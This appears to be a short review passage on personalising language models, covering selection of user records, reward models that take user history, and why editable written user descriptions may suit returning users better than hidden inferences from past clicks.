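Choosing which of a user's records to give a model can improve its output. The system in *Less Is Personal* adds records one at a time and stops when adding another would not be worthwhile, so it may use none. It did better than eight other selection methods on six tasks, such as assigning tags and predicting scores. Its designers argue that a fixed description of a user can lose details that matter for a particular request, but they did not test their system against written personas.

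The model must also be able to use the records. Ma and colleagues found that adding a user's history to a reward model's input made the model worse. It worked better to have another model turn the history into criteria for the current question, or to train the reward model to use the history. The first method brings back a written guess, though a temporary one about a single question. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* offers a useful comparison for such systems, between a judge that sees one expert's past scores and one that sees a mixture of several experts' scores.

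A model can stereotype a rater even without a written description. It may infer that the rater is a second-language reader while it reads the choices, and nobody can see or correct that guess. Raters can also edit "dislikes long answers" far more easily than 50 old clicks. This is a reason to write descriptions for returning users who will read them, even if the descriptions predict slightly less well than past ratings. When the only data is a single anonymous click, there are no past ratings to use instead of a description or to test one against.
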